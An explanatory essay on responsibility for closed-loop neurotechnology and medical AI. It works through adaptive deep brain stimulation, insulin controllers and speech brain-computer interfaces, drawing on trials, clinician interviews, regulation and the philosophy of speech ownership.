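Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes in the brain. A conventional stimulator delivers the same current all day, while an adaptive one adjusts it in response to brain activity. In *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, Haag, Starke and colleagues describe systems that track beta oscillations, a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second. This rhythm is usually stronger when a patient is stiff and slow, and weaker when medicine or stimulation is working.

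Suppose a retired carpenter has such a stimulator. His neurologist records his brain activity before and after he takes his medicine, finds the beta frequency at which the difference is clearest, and sets an upper and a lower threshold for activity at that frequency. She then finds the lowest current that still controls his stiffness and the highest that doesn't slur his speech, say 2.0 and 3.2 milliamps. Within that range, the current gradually rises when his beta activity is above the upper threshold, falls when it is below the lower one, and otherwise stays the same.

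The manufacturer decides how the device measures the signal, which settings the neurologist can choose and the maximum current the hardware can deliver. The carpenter takes his medicine on time and reports changes, and he may be able to switch to steady stimulation if the clinic has allowed it.

If the neurologist sets both thresholds too high, the current will stay at 2.0 milliamps while the patient stiffens every afternoon. The device hasn't malfunctioned, and the neurologist is responsible for correcting the setting. But if a software update changes how the device measures beta activity, the old thresholds may no longer suit the patient, and the manufacturer should have checked for that.

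Programming can be difficult even for a careful specialist. Haag and colleagues cite a research team that observed that it takes time and training, and that some patients never reach the best settings. Follow-up is therefore part of the treatment, because the neurologist may not know whether she chose the right settings until the carpenter has lived with them at home for several weeks.

There is less clinical evidence for closed-loop neurotechnology than for insulin controllers. Haag and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop neurotechnology, including 20 of deep brain stimulation. The largest of those 20 had 18 participants, and half had four or fewer. Only 15 of the 66 studies assessed quality of life after treatment, although every study that used a quality-of-life scale found a significant improvement. Eight studies reported that surgeons had to remove systems.

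ADAPT-PD, a larger trial published in *JAMA Neurology* in 2025, followed people with Parkinson's who were already doing well on steady stimulation. About nine in ten kept roughly as many hours of good movement a day when the adaptive system used two thresholds, as in the carpenter's case, and about eight in ten did when it used one. The participants knew when their stimulation was adaptive. The trial mainly showed that people doing well on steady stimulation could switch without their movement getting worse, so it is weaker evidence for someone whose steady stimulation never worked well. The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system in February 2025.

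### What closed-loop clinicians want to know

Clinicians who work with these devices seem less interested in how an algorithm works than in what it can do to a patient. Schopp, Starke and Ienca interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland for *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025). Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or its number of layers. Six acknowledged that AI models are opaque but were willing to use them. Some compared them with conventional deep brain stimulation, which helps patients even though nobody fully understands how. Two said that clinicians often choose a stimulator's settings by trial and error.

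Seven wanted clearly defined safety limits, because a change in stimulation could be dangerous, for example while a patient is driving. Four wanted to know how the system turns an output into a clinical action. Another concern was whether the training data included patients like theirs, since Parkinson's symptoms vary widely. Four also thought brain signals alone weren't enough and wanted to add information from wearable sensors, videos of movement and patients' own reports.

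They also wanted better evidence of benefit. Three called the field overhyped, and one thought deep brain stimulation already worked so well that adaptive features were unlikely to improve it by 30%.

The interviews were semi-structured, so these numbers count only the clinicians who raised a point, and others may have agreed with it if asked. The 13 clinicians who didn't mention safety limits probably don't object to them.

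Participants also trusted a system more when its recommendations matched their reasoning or "gut feeling". But a system can match a clinician's reasoning by making the same mistakes, and it may differ because it has detected something the clinician missed. One interviewee gave a better example of what clinical knowledge can add. An algorithm had treated a hormone level as an important predictor, and the data scientist liked the result, but the clinician recognised that the hormone only indicated which patients were taking a drug reserved for the very sick.

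*Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a dashboard based partly on these interviews. It would show the patient's brain signals over time alongside symptoms, activity and present stimulation settings. When the AI recommends a change, the clinician would also see the supporting evidence, expected benefit and possible side effects. The carpenter's neurologist could use it to check whether the current rises when the carpenter is actually stiff. The published example contains only dummy data, so it is not yet known whether the display improves decisions.

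The proposal also lets clinicians send feedback that the developer can use to retrain the model. Retraining could improve the device, but it could also change a system the clinician has already authorised, including for patients she has never met.

### Conditions for responsible authorisation

The two traditional conditions for moral responsibility, understanding and control, still apply when nobody examines individual outputs. A clinician can know in advance how a device has worked in similar patients and the most it can do. She can keep that knowledge up to date if someone monitors the patient, and she keeps control if people can stop the device and nobody changes it without her knowledge. Someone has to do each of these jobs, which for the boy's insulin controller might be divided as follows:

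| Condition | What it takes | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for this patient group | Trials in people similar enough to the boy | The doctor who prescribes the controller |
| Bounded actions | Limits that hold even when the prediction is wrong | The manufacturer's head of safety for fixed limits, the doctor for settings |
| Monitoring | Checks that can detect a gradual decline | The diabetes nurse who reviews his records |
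| A working stop | A safe way to turn off automation, which the family has practised | The manufacturer's head of safety for the design, the nurse for the training |
| Change control | Tests before an update, and a warning if it affects treatment | The manager who releases the software |

The clinic's records should name the person who holds each job in the table. "The diabetes team" is a poor entry if each member assumes that another is reading the boy's graphs. The named person also needs enough time and the authority to act. Otherwise they become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

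Limits on individual actions may not be enough. A pump limited only to 6 units an hour could give 144 units in a day, several times what a nine-year-old needs. A controller therefore also needs a limit on total insulin over several hours. The limits should depend as little as possible on the prediction, because they matter most when the prediction is wrong.

Monitoring a closed loop is difficult because the loop can hide its own sensor's errors. Suppose the boy's sensor reads 20% too high. The controller steers the displayed glucose towards 110 mg/dL, so the graph looks good, but his real glucose is about 92. When the display shows a safe 80, his real glucose is about 67, which is too low. A nurse who reviews only the controller's record will find nothing wrong, so she needs an independent measurement, such as a fingerprick test.

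Brain stimulators have the same problem. In *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano consider gradual decline more dangerous than a crash, because a patient would report a device that had obviously stopped but might not notice for months that it was getting worse. They tell surgeons to ask before the operation how anyone would detect a decline, who is responsible and what the plan is. For the carpenter, a good answer would include regular tests of his walking and hand movements and a review of his beta activity.

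Clinicians also have to watch for harms the device doesn't measure. Haag and colleagues describe a long-term study of a stimulator for epilepsy in which 9.8% of participants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or attempted suicide. Most of them had a history of depression. An earlier trial found no significant difference in such events between active and sham stimulation, so the figure doesn't show that the device caused them. But because the device detects seizure activity and not mood, clinicians have to ask patients how they are feeling.

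Authorisation requires far less review than endorsement would. A clinic with 300 patients on insulin controllers would need 50 hours of staff time a month to spend ten minutes on each patient's record. Spending one minute on every dose would take 1,440 hours a day.

Stopping the device has to leave the patient safe. The boy still needs insulin when the automation is off, so his family needs to know how to use the pump manually and have injections ready in case the pump fails. Turning off all stimulation could bring back severe symptoms in the carpenter, so it is better to return him to a steady current he is known to tolerate.

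The company may also stop supporting the device. Tavallaii and colleagues mention people with Argus II retinal implants, who lost support after the maker ended the programme, and people with spinal cord stimulators made by Nuvectra, which collapsed in 2019. A patient may still need an implant after its maker has closed, so somebody should be responsible for finding parts, software and a surgeon.

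### Approving later versions

Tavallaii and colleagues describe a patient whose stimulator has had two software updates since surgery. The consent form names a version the device no longer runs. The patient is doing well, but neither the patient nor the surgeon has agreed to the version now in use.

*The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (2016) argues that informed consent and refusal are central to accountability for such devices. Patients can't consent to each of thousands of changes in stimulation, but they can agree to a range of changes and to the kinds of updates the company may install. They should also know what will happen if they refuse an update, since an old version may stop working with a new phone.

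*Clinical Domain*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, lists the FDA's guidance on "predetermined change control plans" among the rules they now face. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes certain future changes, how it will test them and the risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. The regulator thus authorises a range of updates, much as a clinician authorises a range of doses. The neurologist can't tell from that approval whether the carpenter's thresholds still suit him.

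According to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*, the American Medical Association supports comprehensive annual reviews of "AI-driven clinical review tools", as well as audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. Including guidelines is useful because if doctors lowered the recommended glucose target for children, the boy's settings might need to change even if the software had not.

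### The EU AI Act and the AMA framework

The EU's AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems between manufacturers and professional users. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design a system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it safely. Manufacturers must also make the people in charge aware of automation bias. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the article doesn't require a person to approve every insulin dose.

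Article 26 covers "deployers", such as hospitals. According to Cognizant's summary, they must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the manufacturer and the authorities.

These duties don't yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Those laws apply in the meantime. A simple controller may not count as AI under the Act.

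Article 26 also fits a hospital ward better than a home. Someone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional purpose isn't a deployer, so the boy's parents have none of these duties. It is less clear whether his clinic is the deployer of a pump he wears at school. If the clinic isn't, Article 26 doesn't require anyone to monitor the pump, although the clinic's ordinary duty of care may.

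The reasoning in the AMA's 13 October framework for AI agents also applies to closed-loop devices. Its central principle, quoted by Kallur, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Providers should ask what the AI does, what evidence shows it can do it, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. They should keep reviewing the evidence and the AI's authority once it is in use.

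| Condition | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AMA framework |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for this patient group | Left to other articles and to medical-device law | Performance, benefit and fit with the population |
| Bounded actions | Use according to the instructions | A defined scope of action |
| Monitoring | A design that lets people notice problems, and a duty to monitor | Repeated review of performance |
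| A working stop | A stop that leaves the system in a safe state | Part of the oversight that providers must define |
| Change control | Left to other articles | Reassessment when the technology changes |
| A named person | Competent, trained people with authority | Accountability according to control and knowledge of the risks |

The AMA framework is more useful for deciding whether to trust a device with a task, and the AI Act is more specific about stopping the device. Unlike the AMA framework, the Act will be legally binding. Neither sets a threshold of decline at which a clinic should withdraw its authorisation. The boy's clinic could set its own, for instance by reviewing his treatment whenever his time in range falls by ten percentage points in a month.

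### Answering for actions nobody saw

A critic can object that authorisation only moves the doctor's signature to an earlier date. The doctor who approves the boy's controller in March doesn't know what it will do at three in the morning on 9 June, and she will be asleep when it happens. On this view, if she can't be responsible for a dose she neither saw nor could predict, signing a form three months earlier doesn't make her responsible for it.

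A clinician who authorises a closed-loop insulin controller for a boy has to answer for what she knew and controlled, but not for each dose as if she had chosen it. If he has a dangerous low one night, his parents can ask why she thought the controller suited him, whether she entered the right correction factor and who was reviewing his records. She can answer these questions without having predicted the dose. If everyone did their job well, this may be one of the rare lows for which nobody is to blame.

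Doctors already take responsibility in this way when they prescribe drugs. A doctor who prescribes penicillin can't predict which patient will have a first allergic reaction, but is to blame for prescribing it to someone whose record lists the allergy. A controller differs from a drug because it keeps changing the dose after the doctor authorises it, so it needs limits and continuing review as well as a good initial decision.

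This reply is strongest when the clinician knows the range of the device's outputs. The carpenter's neurologist tested the lowest and highest currents he can receive, 2.0 and 3.2 milliamps, while he sat in front of her. She hasn't seen how he responds to a sudden change in current while driving, and should warn him about driving or restrict the changes until she knows more. The reply is weaker for a device with an almost unlimited variety of outputs, such as a speech decoder.

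The reply fails if the manufacturer updates the device without telling the clinic. Suppose it changes how the boy's controller predicts his glucose. The doctor's evidence was about the old version, and she had no chance to refuse the new one. The objection is then correct about her, and she can't reasonably answer for harm that the change causes. The manager who released the update can answer for that harm, because the company knew about the change, could have tested it and could have waited.

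Notifying clinics would not automatically transfer that responsibility to them. A clinic that gets forty update notices a month, each with ten pages of technical notes, will probably file them unread. The company should handle minor changes itself and tell the clinic clearly about those that affect settings, alarms or monitoring. If the company writes that every child under ten needs a new correction factor before Friday, and the clinic does nothing, the clinic is responsible for failing to act.

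Clinics also cannot solve the problem by refusing all updates. Tandem released both the faulty app and its repair as new versions, so a clinic that had blocked every update after the first injuries would have left some of its patients with pumps that could shut down overnight.

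## How a speech brain-computer interface produces words

A speech brain-computer interface, or speech BCI, turns neural activity related to speech into text or a synthetic voice. Its vocabulary can exceed 100,000 words, and almost any of them can be right in one sentence and badly misleading in another. A clinic therefore can't set a maximum for the output as it can for an insulin dose.

The best evidence about everyday use comes from one man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He joined a trial in 2023, aged 45. He is paralysed, and strangers can't understand his speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that he used a speech BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with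 the 6.3 words per minute he had managed with a head-controlled mouse.

### From an attempt to speak to a sentence

Suppose he wants to tell his neurologist, "I am getting worse." The sentence is invented, but the steps are those of his system:

1. Four small arrays, with 64 electrodes each, sit in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. They record electrical activity from neurons as he tries to move his lips, tongue and jaw.
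2. Every 20 milliseconds, a computer calculates two numbers for each electrode, one for how often nearby neurons fired and one for the power of the signal.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the recent numbers into a probability for each of 39 English speech sounds, or phonemes, and for silence.
4. A language model, which estimates how likely each word is after the words before it, helps to assemble the sounds into words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
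5. The words appear on a screen while he is still speaking, with a delay of about a fifth of a second.
6. When he stops, the computers process the whole sentence again, and a larger language model rescores the leading candidates. This typically takes 1.2 seconds for sentences of under 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones.
7. The final sentence appears. He can have the computer read it aloud in a voice modelled on his own before ALS, type it into an email, or do neither.

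The second round of processing can change words already on the screen, so the user has to read the final sentence even if he watched every word appear.

### How "worse" becomes "better"

Neural signals are noisy, and several words may fit them. The decoder chooses between candidates with a rule that is, in simplified form:

score = neural evidence × (language model's probability)^weight

The neural evidence measures how well the word fits the recorded brain activity. The weight determines how much the language model counts. At a weight of 0 the decoder ignores the language model, and at 1 the language model counts as much as the neural evidence. The decoder then divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get probabilities.

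With invented numbers and a weight of 1, this is what might happen after "I am getting":

| | "worse" | "better" |
|---|---|---|
| Neural evidence | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Language model's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Final probability | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The man tried to say "worse", and his brain activity favoured "worse" over "better" by more than two to one. The system output "better" because "getting better" is more common than "getting worse" in the text its language model learned from.

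If the language model's weight had been below about 0.61, the system would have produced the word "worse". But the language model also corrects many mistakes, and a lower weight would make those corrections less reliable. For example, if the patient asks for "a glass of water" and the neural evidence slightly favours "daughter", the language model will almost certainly correct the error. Developers can look for the weight that produces the fewest wrong words overall, but that method counts "a" instead of "the" as an error equal to "better" instead of "worse".

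Real decoders score whole sentences, so a later word can also change an earlier one. Their mix-ups are also more likely to involve similar sounds. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024), a study of the same man, found that errors tended to occur between phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways. For example, "I feel bad" could become "I feel mad" because the lips close for both *b* and *m*.

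The review *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between fluent output and faithfulness to the neural evidence. It warns that the language model can come to dominate the output, particularly in systems that decode words or meanings instead of sounds. Another review, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026), says that language models raise the question of "who said what". The language model's influence matters most when someone wants to say something unusual, as a person with a rare and fatal disease often may.

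### Mistakes that read well

The neurologist sees "I am getting better" and has no reason to doubt it, because the sentence is grammatical, answers the question, and is something many patients say. If the computer reads it aloud, it uses the man's own voice. The neurologist doesn't see that the final probability was only 0.63. A decoder with no language model might have produced a garbled word, and the neurologist would have asked him to repeat it.

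Card and colleagues published some of the man's real sentences with his ratings of their accuracy. He marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one word wrong, but a reader can't tell which. He marked "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. Other failures are obvious, such as "very decision because you will see so many jokes". A better language model would probably produce fewer of these obvious errors, but it would help less when the wrong sentence still makes sense.

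Even researchers with access to the brain recordings couldn't always tell what the participant had meant. In the 2024 study, Card and colleagues tried to establish the intended wording of 1,189 sentences from free conversation by asking him, considering the context and examining the phoneme probabilities. They succeeded with 925, or 78%. A neurologist in a clinic can use only the first two methods.

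The man knows what he meant, but he has to notice the mistake while following a conversation and planning what to say next. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button on fewer than 1% of the 183,060 sentences, which could still be as many as 1,800.

### Where the loop closes

Whether a speech BCI counts as a closed-loop system depends on the definition. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, calls current speech systems one-directional because they don't stimulate the brain. Card and colleagues describe their text decoder as "quasi-open loop". *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* (2021) uses a looser definition, in which the loop closes when the device decodes speech as it happens and plays the result back to the user.

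The man's system forms a loop, though a slower one than an insulin pump's. He sees the decoder's output and can change how he speaks, which changes the brain activity the decoder receives next. At first he made sounds as he tried to talk. Later, without being told to, he switched to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50. According to Khajehnejad and colleagues, experiments show that users adapt their neural strategies to a decoder's behaviour, sometimes in ways that improve its performance.

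After each sentence, the man rates the result, and the system retrains its decoder in the background on the sentences he has confirmed as correct. About two-thirds of new sentences go into training and the rest into a test set, and the system keeps an update only if it improves performance on the test set. This lets the decoder follow gradual changes in his brain signals, and on most days he needed little or no deliberate calibration.

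A weakness of this method is that his ratings are used both to train the decoder and to test it. If he tries to say "worse" but marks "I am getting better" as correct because he is tired or distracted, the brain activity for "worse" is labeled "better" in the training data. One such error among thousands of examples would hardly matter. If he regularly accepted the same mistake, the decoder could learn it, and the test set might not reveal the problem because it would contain the same wrong labels. Similarly, an insulin controller might not detect a fault in the sensor it relies on.

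### Speed and accuracy

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate. They give the participant a sentence to say, count the words the decoder inserted, left out or replaced, and divide by the number of words in the sentence. Multiplying this rate by the speed in words per minute gives the number of errors per minute, which is closer to what a listener experiences.

The results below come from five studies, each of one person. Card and colleagues reported the 2024 and 2026 figures. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) reports a system with a large vocabulary. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes another 2023 system, which also animated a face on a screen, and *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, another 2026 review, gives the result of a first trial in 2021.

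| Trial | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate | Wrong words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, home user mouthing words | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% | 1.7 |
| 2026, home user making sounds | 125,000 | 30.6 | Under 1% | About 0.3 or fewer |
| 2024, the same man | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| 2023, text, voice and animated face | 1,024 | 78 | 25% | 19.5 |
| 2023, text | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% | 14.8 |
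| 2023, the same participant, small vocabulary | 50 | 62 | 9.1% | 5.6 |
| 2021, text | 50 | 15.2 | 25.6% | 3.9 |

The 2023 systems were much faster than earlier ones, but they got a word wrong every three or four seconds. The paper on the large-vocabulary system described its 24% error rate as probably still too high for everyday use. Within a year the rate had fallen to about a tenth of that, though in a different person with twice as many electrodes in the speech area.

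The home user was about 60% faster with silent speech than with voiced speech, but the output had at least five times as many wrong words per minute. He evidently thought the effort saved was worth the extra errors.

Error rates are hard to compare without knowing the task. In a 2020 study listed by He and colleagues, the best participant's error rate was about 3%, but the decoder only had to recognise repeated readings of the same 50 sentences. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) write in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that text on a screen may be a choice from a list, an exact transcription or a reconstruction of the meaning, and that these need different tests.

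Accuracy is also easier to score when the user reads a sentence from a screen than in ordinary conversation, where only the user knows the intended words. At home, the man rated 53.3% of his sentences as completely correct straight away. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors fell evenly across words, about 6% of the words were wrong, or roughly three a minute at his average speed. The estimate is crude, and he improved over the period, but it fits Card and colleagues' comment that accuracy wasn't consistently as high in conversation as in the tests.

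Longer sentences are more likely to contain an error. With a word error rate of 3.5%, a 10-word sentence has about a 70% chance of being entirely correct, and an 18-word sentence has a 53% chance.

### Streaming voice

*Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a "brain-to-voice" system for people with ALS that synthesises sound within 10 milliseconds, whereas a text system waits until the end of a sentence before reading it aloud. The user hears the voice while trying to speak and can adjust to it, as people do with their natural voices. The system also captures some of the intended pace and intonation, and stayed silent when the user coughed or other people were talking.

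Such a short delay leaves no time to review the output, so everyone in the room hears a wrong sound when the user does. *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* (2024) describes an earlier synthesiser that played its output after a deliberate delay. That system covered only six command words, however, and listeners recognised 80% of the words it produced.

Streaming voice is also harder to understand than decoded text. The University of California, Davis, whose researchers developed the 10-millisecond system, reported in 2025 that listeners understood almost 60% of its words, compared with 4% of the participant's unaided speech. That would be a poor result for a text decoder, but many of this system's failures sound like mumbling because it doesn't use a language model to tidy up the sentence. Listeners who hear a mumble know to ask again, which they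 might not do if they heard a clear but wrong "better".

### Inner speech

All the text systems in the table decode attempts to speak, which are tiring for someone who is paralysed. Decoding imagined speech could be less tiring, but it might pick up words the user never meant to share.

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) found clear signals of inner speech in the motor cortex of four participants, similar to those of attempted speech. The researchers could decode imagined sentences in real time, as well as some of what participants said to themselves while counting or remembering a sequence. These findings contradict a view in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023), which considered it likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain's speech-motor regions. If it did, a decoder with electrodes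 only in those regions would have little access to private thoughts.

The same study tested ways to prevent inner speech from being decoded by accident. Signals from inner and attempted speech differed along what the researchers call a "motor-intent" dimension, so a decoder can learn to treat inner speech as silence and respond only to attempted speech. For users who want to communicate by inner speech, the researchers tested a password that the user says silently, "chitty chitty bang bang", which the system recognised more than 98% of the time. The password takes a few seconds per session, but once it has unlocked the system, it no longer prevents stray thoughts from being decoded.

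### Release, confirmation, correction and veto

The home user has several ways to stop a wrong sentence from going out. He controls the system's screen with his eyes, selecting a button by looking at it for half a second to a second (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*).

| Step | What he does | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| End the sentence | Selects "Done" or stays silent | Up to 1 second, or 6 seconds of silence |
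| Confirm | Chooses one of four ratings, from correct to incorrect | Up to 1 second, plus reading time |
| Release | Selects a button to speak or type the text | Up to 1 second |
| Correct by sentence | Picks from a list of alternatives | 18 seconds, for sentences averaging 9 words |
| Correct by word | Replaces, adds or deletes words | 46 seconds, for sentences averaging 18 words |
| Veto | Leaves the sentence unspoken and tries again | The time to say it again |

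Ending a sentence by silence can slow communication considerably. A 14-word sentence takes 15 seconds at 56 words per minute, and six seconds of waiting reduces the effective speed to 40. Correcting a sentence takes far longer. An 18-word sentence takes about 19 seconds to say and another 46 to correct word by word, which reduces his effective speed to about 17 words per minute. That is still more than twice as fast as his head mouse, but too slow to keep up in a lively conversation.

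The first version of the interface had no correction tools, so its user had to repeat the whole sentence if one word was wrong. Peracha and colleagues then developed three designs with him. Across the three designs, the average time he spent on corrections rose from 19 to 34 to 62 seconds. Of the sentences he chose to correct, the share he ended up marking as fully correct went from 40% to 41% to 59%. He seems to have thought the extra accuracy was worth the time, at least for those sentences.

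A language model also suggests the replacement words, so they tend to fit the sentence. This helps when the decoder has produced nonsense, but is less helpful when the user wants an unusual word, which he may have to type letter by letter with his eyes. Typing was the most successful editing method, leaving 76% of sentences fully correct, compared with 65% for the other options.

Across all 183,060 sentences, he corrected 12.9%, left 26.1% as mostly correct and marked 7.7% as incorrect, so about a third still contained mistakes when he moved on. Leaving a mistake can be reasonable. If his daughter has understood that he is hot and wants the air conditioning on, fixing one word would waste their time, but he may want every word right in a report for work or an answer to a doctor.

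These controls give him executory control, meaning he decides whether a message goes out and which one, but they have gaps. The words appear on the screen as he speaks, so anyone looking at it can read a sentence before he rejects it. A care partner can also select the buttons with an ordinary mouse, which is useful if the eye tracker fails but means a click doesn't prove he made the choice. When he turns on privacy mode, the system saves no data. This protects his conversations but leaves no record to consult if he and a listener later disagree about what he said.

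The easiest way to check an important statement may be to ask the patient a question he can answer without the decoder. A neurologist who reads "I am getting better" could ask, "So you're stronger than last month?" and have him look up for yes or down for no. This takes a few seconds, and his answer doesn't pass through a language model.

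## Responsibility for decoded speech

When the man with ALS looks up to confirm a decoded sentence, he does the clinician's job in the advisory model. He checks the output against his own knowledge of what he was trying to say, which is independent of the software, and accepts or rejects it.

No clinician could check the decoded words for the user, since he uses his speech BCI at home and only he knows which word he intended. Although a doctor can reasonably refuse a dangerous dose on a patient's behalf, requiring a doctor to approve a patient's sentences before they are spoken would also be censorship.

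Another option is to treat the user as endorsing each output and being responsible for it. Whether he has the attention, time and power to reject an output depends on his health and the device's design. His knowledge of what he meant is also less certain than it seems, because people often start talking before they know exactly what they will say.

### Accuracy and control

Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, separate several things that "the device works" could mean:

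| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | Each stage of the system faithfully represents the stage before | The decoder's sound probabilities match the brain activity |
| Semantic accuracy | The output says what the user wanted to say | The user means "worse" and the screen shows "worse" |
| Executory control | The user decides whether anything is said, and which message | He selects the button that speaks the sentence |
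| Guidance control | The user can influence how the message forms as it is produced | He sees a wrong word appear and rephrases the rest |
| Veto control | The user can stop speech that has already started | He cuts off the voice halfway through a sentence |

When "I am getting worse" became "I am getting better", the early stages of the system were technically accurate, but the language model made the result semantically inaccurate. A language model can also repair a word the user formed badly, so that the sentence matches what he meant but not the signal.

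Semantic accuracy is hard to assess in conversation. A user may know that she wants to object to a plan before she has chosen any words, which Maslen and Rainey call a hazy intention. She works out what she wants to say partly by saying it, so she may have no finished sentence to compare with the output.

Movement is usually simpler than speech. One brain-controlled wheelchair that Maslen and Rainey describe takes four commands (forward, stop, left and right) and avoids obstacles by itself. A user who wants to cross the room may not mind which route the chair takes. In speech the wording matters, because the same point can be made kindly or cruelly. Maslen and Rainey therefore think that guidance control is more important for speech than for movement, even if it makes speaking somewhat slower.

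The contrast is weaker for practical speech. A man who asks for the air conditioning wants cooler air, and his exact words matter about as much as the wheelchair's route. The review *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes expressive from instrumental uses of a speech BCI and suggests that users could switch between settings for each.

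Users can lose control for reasons unrelated to language models. According to van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, the brain area that speech BCIs record from is also active when a person listens, so a decoder might mistake what the user hears for what the user wants to say. The user's brain signals can change as a disease progresses. A hacker could, in principle, make the device say anything.

Many systems use a separate program to detect when the user is trying to speak. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* reports that a 2021 system detected 98% of attempts to say a word, and so missed 2%. The detection rate doesn't measure how often a device speaks when its user didn't intend to, which matters more for executory control.

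Maslen and Rainey compare speech BCIs with predictive text on a phone. A person texting can see the draft and has to press "send", but Maslen and Rainey expected continuous BCI speech to have no drafting stage. The home user's text system has one, so it gives him more executory control than they foresaw. A streaming voice fits their description better because it offers guidance control but no draft to reject.

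### Ownership and responsibility

Ownership of speech is the degree to which decoded speech represents the user and the user accepts it as her own. According to Maslen and Rainey, a user owns a sentence if she would endorse it after critical reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. She might endorse it because it fits her character, meaning her lasting values, desires and beliefs. If it doesn't fit, she would need to be able to give other reasons for standing by it.

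Responsibility for producing a sentence depends on different facts, because it requires enough control over the device or enough knowledge of what it might do. The two assessments can therefore differ.

A user can be responsible for decoded speech without owning it. Suppose a woman knows that her speech BCI occasionally voices a passing thought, but she leaves it on during a funeral and it says, "How dull." She is to blame for leaving it on, because she could foresee an interruption. But she doesn't own the remark, because she rejects the thought and never meant to share it. It would be unfair to treat her as someone who set out to insult the dead man's family.

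Suppose an engineer testing the user's device remotely triggers one of her saved phrases, "Thank you, you've been wonderful", just as her carer is leaving. The user neither started the sentence nor could have expected it. But it is what she thinks of the carer, and she is glad to have said it. She owns the sentence even though she is not responsible for producing it.

Ownership also differs from feeling in control. Maslen and Rainey point out that users of a robotic arm can feel estranged from a movement even though the arm did what they intended. Semantic accuracy doesn't guarantee ownership either, since a user could disown an intrusive thought even if a device reproduced it word for word.

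Maslen and Rainey's test may attribute ordinary requests to a person too easily. If a man who likes both drinks asks for coffee and the decoder produces "I'd like tea", the sentence fits his character, so he might count as owning a request he never made. Maslen and Rainey present their account as a preliminary sketch, and say that procedures for verifying a person's wishes in important decisions may need a higher standard. They are right to add this, because an operation can fit everything a patient values even though he hasn't decided to have it.

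### Rainey's account of the speaker

Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, asks what control users need to be responsible for the speech their devices produce. He adapts a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for actions that come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. A trained user who knows roughly how reliable a speech BCI is can accept the device in this way without thereby accepting everything it produces.

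Rainey gives two versions of an example in which a BCI user is listening to a long conference talk. In one, she involuntarily thinks "when will this end?" and the device says it aloud. In the other, she deliberately thinks it in frustration, but only to herself, and the device still says it aloud. In both versions, her brain activity caused the interruption and the device decoded the signal accurately, but she didn't choose to interrupt the speaker.

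Rainey concludes that users are responsible for decoded speech only if they both cause it and have what he calls regulative control over it. This is the power to produce or prevent an utterance and to settle what it meant. In practice, users must be able to disavow a sentence as well as claim it. He suggests giving them a "first listen", so that they can check a sentence before anyone else hears it.

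Regulative control matters even when the words are right and the user meant to say them. "When will this end?" could express boredom, hunger or impatience to ask the speaker a question. Anyone can be misunderstood this way, but a BCI user may find it harder to add a quick explanation or change her tone. Rainey thinks listeners should therefore give her more latitude.

People who can disavow decoded speech could abuse that power. For example, a man who meant to insult his brother could blame the decoder. Rainey argues that judgments about where an utterance came from should be open to revision in proportion to the uncertainty, including uncertainty about the AI's part in it. If the decoder's record shows that two words were almost equally likely, the man's denial is easy to believe. It is harder to believe if he read the sentence, released it and then repeated it. But there may be no record,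 and even a record may not settle what he meant. Listeners often have to decide whether to trust him, as they do when anyone says a remark came out wrong.

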